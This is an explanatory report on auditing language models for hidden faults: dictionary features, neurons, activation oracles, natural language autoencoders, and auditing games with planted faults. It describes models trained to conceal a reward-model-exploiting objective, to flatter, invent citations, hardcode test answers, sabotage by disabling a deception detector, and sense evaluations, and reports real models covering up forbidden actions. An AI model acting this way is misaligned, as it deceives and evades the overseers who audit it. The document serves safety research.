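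Gerasimov and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues, who argued for this reason in a 2025 study that dictionary features are not the model's basic units. In one of their examples, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

A search for a narrow concept may find nothing because a broader feature covers it, so the auditor should try more general terms and a larger dictionary. A search can also miss a broad concept if the dictionary has split it into several features with more specific labels. Those features may not matter equally, since features that look alike can differ in their effect on the output, as the two "green" features did.

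### Different seeds, different features

A dictionary starts training from random weights, which a program generates from a number called a seed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 layer, using the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. They counted a feature as present in another dictionary if that dictionary had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it appeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%.

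The results depend on the dictionary's design. The table compares three designs with similar numbers of active features. ReLU is the penalty design described earlier, TopK is the fixed-number design described earlier, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
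| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The share of unstable features in the TopK dictionary fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million tokens gave nearly the same reconstruction quality as training on 500 million, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Good reconstruction therefore does not indicate that another training run would produce the same features.

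Unstable features have less effect on the model's predictions on average. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones harmed the predictions much less. Their labels mentioned fragments of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. But unstable features are still important to an auditor looking for a planted trigger phrase, because they tend to represent things like rare strings of letters.

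Unstable features occupy a similar subspace in every dictionary, even though their individual directions change. A subspace is a region like a plane within three-dimensional space. The main directions of the subspace from one dictionary described the unstable features of the others well.

The three directions at 120 degrees show how this can happen. If activations point in all directions in the plane equally often, the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees would reconstruct them just as well on average. Each new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the nearest old one, so none would count as a match, even though both sets span the same plane.

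To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared with almost every seed, while those in the plane did so only about 25% of the time. The experiment shows that overlapping features can cause instability, but not that they cause all of it. In the real model, the unstable features occupy a subspace equivalent to about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable features, so knowing that subspace narrows a search only slightly.

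Searching dictionaries trained from several seeds improves the odds of finding a given feature. If a feature appears in 25% of runs, four dictionaries have a 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68% chance of including it. If it appears in 5% of runs, it takes 14 dictionaries to reach a 50% chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a single dictionary from the features that recurred most often, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. This dictionary suits an auditor who needs reproducible results, but it is a poor choice for finding rare content because it leaves out features that seldom recur.

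### Circles, curves and surfaces

Some concepts need more than one direction to represent them. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* describes networks that represent the days of the week as seven directions in a plane, so that a rotation turns each day into the next. If the days are evenly spaced, neighbours are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart, and the cosine between the directions for two days is 0.62 for neighbours, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart.

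A dictionary might well have a feature for each day, but the list of seven labels leaves out their order, which is in the angles between them. It can also give a wrong reading. On this circle, adding the directions for Monday and Wednesday gives

2 × cos(51.4°) × Tuesday ≈ 1.25 × Tuesday.

A dictionary that favours few active features would represent a text about Monday and Wednesday as a text about Tuesday. A real model may avoid this by using extra dimensions to tell the two texts apart.

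Quantities that vary continuously are even harder to list. Two numbers specify a position on a circle exactly, but a dictionary that can use only one feature at a time needs 32 features, spaced about 11 degrees apart, to keep the squared error below 1%. A larger dictionary would divide the circle into even smaller pieces, so splitting has no natural stopping point.

Curved representations also complicate experiments that change a feature's strength. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a model that stores the position of a simulated car along a curved path in its activations. When the researchers moved the activation in a straight line between two positions, the output became garbled along the way. Sometimes the line crossed a different part of the path, and the car jumped to the corresponding place. An auditor who tried this edit and got garbled output might wrongly conclude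 that the model does not represent position.

Other concepts fill small subspaces. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a method from Goodfire showed that image models represent rabbits in a few dimensions, with ears in one place and faces in another. This may also explain some of the differences between seeds, since many sets of single directions can cover such a subspace equally well.

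If no feature matches a date, an amount or a location, the auditor can collect texts for many known values, average the activations for each value and plot the averages. A ring or a curve would show that the model represents the quantity even though the dictionary has no entry for it. The auditor can also do without a fixed list. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains a model to describe each activation in ordinary language.

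### The dispute over neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding. Several studies in 2026 challenged this view.

They concern neurons in the MLP, a part of each layer where every unit applies its own nonlinear function. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total that passes from layer to layer. Many dictionaries instead describe this running total, whose individual positions have no special role.

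Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with dictionary features on grammar. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". The team looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for the choice, and scored it by

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with no units) / (preference of the full model − preference with no units).

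"Preference" is how much the model favours the right verb form. The team removed units by fixing them at their average values. A perfect circuit scores 1, and removing it should eliminate this preference.

About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, so the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from dictionary features. Earlier comparisons had measured the MLP's output, where the neurons are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons before they are mixed made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. This is strong evidence that a few neurons control this behaviour, but it doesn't show that those neurons have simple meanings or that less regular behaviour also has small circuits.

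Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), where he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts each end as a pole. Another 7% of poles have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view. One of its standard examples was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. Another example was a circuit that seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recover, but Cammarata found that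 nothing in the later layers uses that combination of neurons.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that start with one meaning and add related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Some mixtures turn out on closer inspection not to be mixtures. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that fired on "pr" and on apparently random web addresses. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words.

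Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Comparing that figure with the 1.7% of neurons his 2023 project found interpretable overstates the progress, because the earlier project studied an older model, GPT-2 XL, and used different standards. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, in which he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in the same model.

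A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, for the reasons given in the section on checking labels. Tigges and colleagues also report that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. For example, one responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.

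Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look to him like neurons with multiple meanings. "V shapes" may be a good description of a neuron, but an auditor who used that neuron to search for cats would also get cars and flames.

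Nanda's other objection is more serious. According to Hindustan Times, he argues that understanding each neuron doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons can mean something different in combination. A neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could together form part of a dangerous plan. The same objection applies to dictionary features, and labelling every combination is impractical. A million neurons form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. At $200 per million labels, labelling every pair would cost $100 million, and every triple about $33 trillion.

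In the passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata proposes mapping the whole network instead of searching for one concept such as deception, because each neuron that researchers understand limits the possible explanations for the neurons connected to it. The plan is reasonable, but auditors can't use the map until researchers have made it.

### Anthropic's tests of neurons

In November 2026, two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program tested neurons more directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's running total. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

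One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what makes this neuron fire doesn't mention John, so searching such descriptions for "John" would miss the neuron. The search would find it if the index also listed the words each neuron promotes.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so an auditor may find parts of the fact by searching for its subject. But no single neuron represents the whole fact, and switching one off may have no visible effect.

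*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their descriptions and the words they make the model more likely to produce. These neurons generally did better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore most useful for this task when the auditor has no labelled examples, and they don't require a dictionary of features either.

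The second post also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes the experiment, which used 23 public models and 1,987 multiple-choice questions. The models' accuracy had fallen toward chance, but when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers, the correct answer still ranked first in 14 models for most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

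In the models that seemed to have forgotten most successfully, certain neurons had become 20 to 100 times as active on cybersecurity text. These neurons disrupted the calculation of the answer but did not remove the knowledge behind it. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the answers back, while restoring random neurons did almost nothing. A list of individual neurons was enough to find the mechanism that hid the knowledge, even though the knowledge itself may have been spread across many neurons. The study did not test whether the models could help anyone carry out an attack.

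### Are the tools or the networks to blame?

Several of these results help separate the two explanations because the researchers changed the tool but not the network. GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to about 70% must come from better tools or looser standards. Arora and colleagues made their circuits 100 times smaller by measuring the same model at a different point. In one GPT-2 layer, the unstable share of features ranged from 0.3% to 9.8% across dictionaries with different designs but similar numbers of active features.

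*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from separate directions, as the theory behind dictionaries assumes, so every missed feature was a failure of the autoencoder. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another leading design recovered only 3 of 3,200. When feature frequencies varied realistically, even TopK missed more than half.

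Cammarata changed the network instead. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. After he improved the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Neurons also remained mostly interpretable in versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and those in the smaller versions represented broader concepts instead of mixtures of unrelated ones. This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for the uninterpretable neurons in that image model, but language models may be different.

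Better dictionaries can't remove every limit. When 20 features share a plane, many sets of directions fit the data equally well. A method that looks for subspaces can describe the plane, but it won't produce a separate entry for each feature. The network also contains facts that depend on many neurons and combinations whose parts matter only together. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need different tools for different parts of a model, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

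The tools probably explain most of the missing features that are rare but otherwise simple, while the networks explain most of the trouble with shapes and combinations. An auditor with labelled examples can test which applies to a particular concept:

| Result on new examples | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe works on the original activations but not on the rebuilt ones | The dictionary dropped the concept | Another dictionary, or the probe itself |
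| A linear probe works on both, but no single feature does | The concept is spread over several features | Groups of features |
| A linear probe fails, but a small nonlinear classifier works | The concept is not a single direction | Plots of the activations, or a subspace method |
| Both fail | The concept is absent, or the layer or examples are unsuitable | Other layers and more varied examples |

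The third result needs a control, because a nonlinear classifier can compute a concept that the model never represents. The auditor should train the same classifier on the embeddings that enter the first layer. If it does equally well there, its success reflects information in the input words rather than anything the model computed.

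## Running a whole audit and judging the result

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by running it on a model whose fault they already know. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and auditors who don't know what the fault is try to find it.

### A model trained to exploit its grader

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported a game in which four teams investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its hidden objective involved reward models, the programs that score an assistant's answers during training so that it learns to give higher-scoring ones. Reward models can have biases, such as a preference for flattery, and an assistant can learn to exploit them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same model, describe two stages of training:

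1. The model learned from invented documents about a University of Oxford study that never took place. The documents list 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and disfavouring advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The other five biases tested whether the model had learned to seek high scores from reward models in general, since a model that had only picked up 47 habits would have no reason to act on them.

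*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The team that failed could only query the model. This result doesn't show whether access to the weights or the training data made the difference, but later experiments on the same model suggest that the data mattered a great deal. AI agents playing the game succeeded with a feature dictionary trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first dictionary was partly a complicated way to search the training data by meaning.

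Those agents won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, often because they fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and tried a dictionary that had not been trained on the invented documents. They summed each feature's activation on the token that opens the assistant's answer across all the prompts in one training set, then examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these fired on the invented documents and wherever the model acted on a bias, for example when it added needless decimals, recommended films or told users to vote.

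An auditor might still have overlooked this feature. In the original Llama, it fires mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so a label written from ordinary text would not mention reward models. The researchers already knew the biases when they examined the feature and did not test whether anyone else would have understood it.

They also tried to get the model to reveal its objective. It had been trained to conceal the objective only in the assistant's answers, so one method was to make it write the user's next message. On the original model, this revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, which gives about a 70% chance of at least one revealing sample in 100. On the rebuilt model, it almost never worked. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another with the same objective.

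### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Auditors can narrow the search if they have a copy of the model from before the training they suspect. They run the same text through both versions and calculate

difference = activation in the new version − activation in the old version.

Subtracting the old version's activation from the new version's removes whatever the two have in common. Suppose a sentence about the weather produces the activation (0.50, 0.20) in the old version and (0.53, 0.24) in the new one. The difference is (0.03, 0.04), which points in the same direction as (0.6, 0.8), the pattern for "bridge" in the first section. The new training has made the model represent bridges slightly even when the text has nothing to do with them. This would be hard to notice in the new version alone, because the difference is less than a tenth as long as the activation.

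The auditor can then look for dictionary features that point in the same direction, or amplify the difference and read what the model writes. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent with these tools identified the subject of the new training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

The same study found that training on a narrow subject changes a small, easily readable part of a model's activations. Researchers usually plant faults through narrow training, so the method may work less well on faults that develop gradually during broader training. It also can't reveal a fault that the old version already had.

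### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions given to the other model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the text that produced the activations.

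Each question contains placeholder tokens. At these positions, the program adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

new h = h + |h| × v / |v|.

If h is (4, 3) and v is (0.03, 0.04), the small difference in the last example, the program adds (3, 4). A small difference between two versions of a model therefore has as much effect on the oracle as a full activation.

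In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, the models followed hidden instructions written in code, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier method. Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle differences between two versions of a model, one of which had learned to give risky financial, sporting or medical advice. The oracle identified the subject of the advice about as well as a specialised method that needs tuning for each task.

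For the tests with secrets, the team wrote two questions and kept whichever worked better on a separate set of prompts. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't choose a question this way, and the wording matters. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked why an assistant had answered as it did about bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

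*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) traces some of the weaknesses to the standard training data. As a partial solution, it proposes using better example conversations and taking activations from several layers at once.

### Describing an activation in sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question about it. It consists of two language models: a verbaliser, which describes the activation in a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A sparse autoencoder also compresses and rebuilds an activation, but it can use only the features in its dictionary, whereas sentences can combine concepts that no one has listed together.

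Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model under study. A plain copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation, so both copies first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary text. Joint training then repeats these steps:

1. The model under study reads some text, and the program records an activation h.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of h.
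3. The reconstructor turns each description z into an activation R(z), and the program calculates the error |h − R(z)|².
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions with small errors. At the same time, the reconstructor's weights change to make its errors smaller.

The summaries alone let the reconstructor explain about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Joint training raised this to 60–80%.

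Step 4 rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Invented detail is a more serious problem. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser produced a description that included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a particular set of records that the text does not mention. Such errors were common, and further training did not make them rarer. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. An auditor should therefore read many descriptions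 and look for what they share.

The team could count these errors because anyone can compare a description with the text. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects can't be checked this way, and the verbaliser might add inferences that the activation does not contain. The auditor needs other evidence for those claims.

The amount of text the method has to generate also limits its use. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token in a 10,000-token conversation would produce 5 million tokens of text.

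### Repeating the hidden-objective game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on the model from the 2025 game. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. To succeed, the agent's report had to establish that the model knew its odd habits matched documented biases of reward models, rather than merely note the chocolate.

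| Training data the agent could search | What happened |
|---|---|
| None | Agents with the autoencoder sometimes succeeded, which earlier tools had not reliably managed |
| The early corpus, including the invented documents | Search alone worked well, and the autoencoder added nothing |
| All the training data | The autoencoder helped, but agents did worse than with the early corpus alone |

The last result is surprising because having more data made the agents' search less successful. They seemed to assume the fault came from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched the data from those stages. When they had only the early corpus, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once.

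A sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any of the three conditions. It had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Both it and the natural language autoencoder were trained on general text that didn't include the invented documents. But the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the audited model, which had learned from those documents. An auditor with access to the model's weights could also build a natural language autoencoder from a copy of the model.

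According to Noqta, agents with the natural language autoencoder found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the baselines. That is a large improvement, but it still means failing in about seven runs out of eight. If each run had an independent 12% chance, ten runs would have a

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72%

chance of at least one success. The auditor would then have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

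The choice of layer mattered too. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model covered individual biases but not reward models. The team also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals. This was reasonable, since the old rules favoured evidence from the training data, but it makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones.

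### Fifty-six models with planted faults

A single game can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench*, released in February 2026, has 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B and covers 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, two models were trained on example conversations and two on documents describing it. One model in each pair was trained more strongly not to confess to the behaviour.

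An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
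| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Pushing activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts. Without it, the agent used the tools badly or not at all. For example, the agent never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Pushing the model toward honesty did harm because the model often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent investigated them.

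Tools that use the model's internals helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

The interpretability tools did help in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With dictionary features, it succeeded in 8, because features about AI governance led it to ask about policy. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14.

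An agent can also fail to recognise the right evidence when a tool finds it. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The dictionary had a relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might do better, so a tool's low scores partly reflect the agent using it.

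Allowing ten guesses inflates these success rates, since a real auditor needs to know which guess to believe. All 56 models also have a planted fault, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a model that has none.

### A blind audit that included harmless models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game for which Anthropic's researchers trained five models. They trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, and the other two were harmless. An AI agent tested all five in about 2,100 conversations, following the procedure Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which were the saboteurs.

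He identified all five models correctly. In one conversation, a saboteur that was supposed to repair a program for detecting deception by AI systems disabled the detection instead. The auditor put the probability that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The game included only two harmless models, so it provides little evidence about false alarms. An auditor who wrongly accuses half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

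The AI agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but they disappeared in the averages. Suppose 10 conversations out of 2,100 score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2. The average is

(10 × 10 + 2,090 × 2) / 2,100 ≈ 2.04,

barely above the 2.00 of a model with no such conversations. The human auditor found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations, and auditors should do this whatever the averages are.

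These saboteurs had no training in hiding their intentions or recognising tests. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test, and it might not write down its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6 by describing 50 random tokens from each response. They flagged a response if any description indicated that the model thought it was being tested. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. On ordinary coding conversations, they flagged 4% of responses.

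The measure is sensitive to invented detail. If 1 description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, it would flag about 5% of responses. The rate generally fell when the team rewrote evaluations to look more realistic, which is more convincing evidence.

### Why Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian

The same team used natural language autoencoders while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language when the user had written only in English. The auditors had no obvious word to search for in the training data, because a search for Russian text would mostly return ordinary Russian documents.

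The team began by reading descriptions of the activations in a conversation that had ended in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was really Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, which could explain this, but descriptions of activations from before that word already referred to Russian. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

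They next counted the language names in the descriptions for five conversations, each of which had switched to a different language. In each case, the language of the eventual answer appeared well before the model began to write in it. Other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the verbaliser was not naming languages at random.

The model guessed users' native languages so readily that the team suspected it had learned to do so from faulty training examples. They thought someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of the user's "real" language and reply in it. The team later found training data that matched this description.

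Finding the pairs is strong evidence for the explanation, because the team had predicted what they would look like. Retraining the model without them would test their influence directly. The autoencoder helped the team decide what to look for. After that, an ordinary program could list every example whose prompt and answer are in different languages, although it would also return genuine translation exercises.

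In another case from the same audit, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. To check this, the team looked at dictionary features and found one for numbers ending in 91 that was active before the calculator replied. A fixed list of features was useful here because the auditors already had a specific explanation to test.

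### A change of priorities at Anthropic

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

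One reason is that auditors may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly. Another reason is that models have misbehaved outside tests, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

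Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems a year earlier. Both teams are putting less effort into full explanations, so auditors can't count on having a complete list of a model's features soon.

### What an audit report should state

A reader can judge an audit only if the report says what the auditors searched and how much they would probably have missed. For an audit of the bogus fever remedy, the main entries might look like this:

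| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% of the final training corpus; one middle layer of the released model; no access to the data from later training |
| Queries | 60 keyword queries in four languages and 15 similarity searches, all listed, including those that found nothing |
| Estimated recall | The searches found 12 of 20 test pages that a colleague had planted |
| Controls | The same procedure on ten models that had not trained on the remedy, with one false alarm |
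| Claims tested | Presence and representation, but not influence or action |

**Coverage.** An audit report should name the exact versions of the corpus and model, and the parts that the auditors could not examine. For internal searches, it should also list the layers, the dictionary and the text used to collect activations. In the repeated game, finding the connection to reward models depended on searching the right layer.

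Listing the failed queries lets a later auditor try something different. It also shows how many attempts the original auditors made before they found a striking result.

**Recall.** To estimate recall, a colleague can add test pages to a copy of the index without telling the auditors what they say. Finding 12 of 20 gives a recall of 60%, with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 0.11,

so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 82%. Even finding all 20 would leave room for a search that misses up to 14% of such pages, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Real pages may also be harder to find than planted ones, especially if someone wanted to hide them. For faults in the model itself, the equivalent is to run the audit on models with planted faults, as *AuditBench* does.

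**Controls.** Auditors should apply the same procedure to models without the fault, preferably without knowing which models those are. These models should otherwise resemble the suspect model. In the sabotage game, all five models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which is partly why the averages were uninformative.

These figures matter most when an audit finds nothing. Let p be the probability of a fault before the audit, and s the share of such faults that the audit would find. If the audit never accuses a sound model, the probability of a fault after it finds nothing is

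p × (1 − s) / (p × (1 − s) + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 20%. With the best tool in *AuditBench*, s is 58%, and the probability falls to about 10%. On the hardest group of models in that benchmark, the average success rate was 22%, which leaves the probability at 16%. With a method that succeeds 12% of the time, it is 18%.

Repeating the same search helps less than the formula suggests, because the attempts often fail for the same reason. A keyword search that lacks the right word will miss the page every time, and an agent that wrongly attributes the fault to late training may keep searching the wrong data. An auditor who has found nothing will usually learn more by changing the method, the layer or the part of the corpus.
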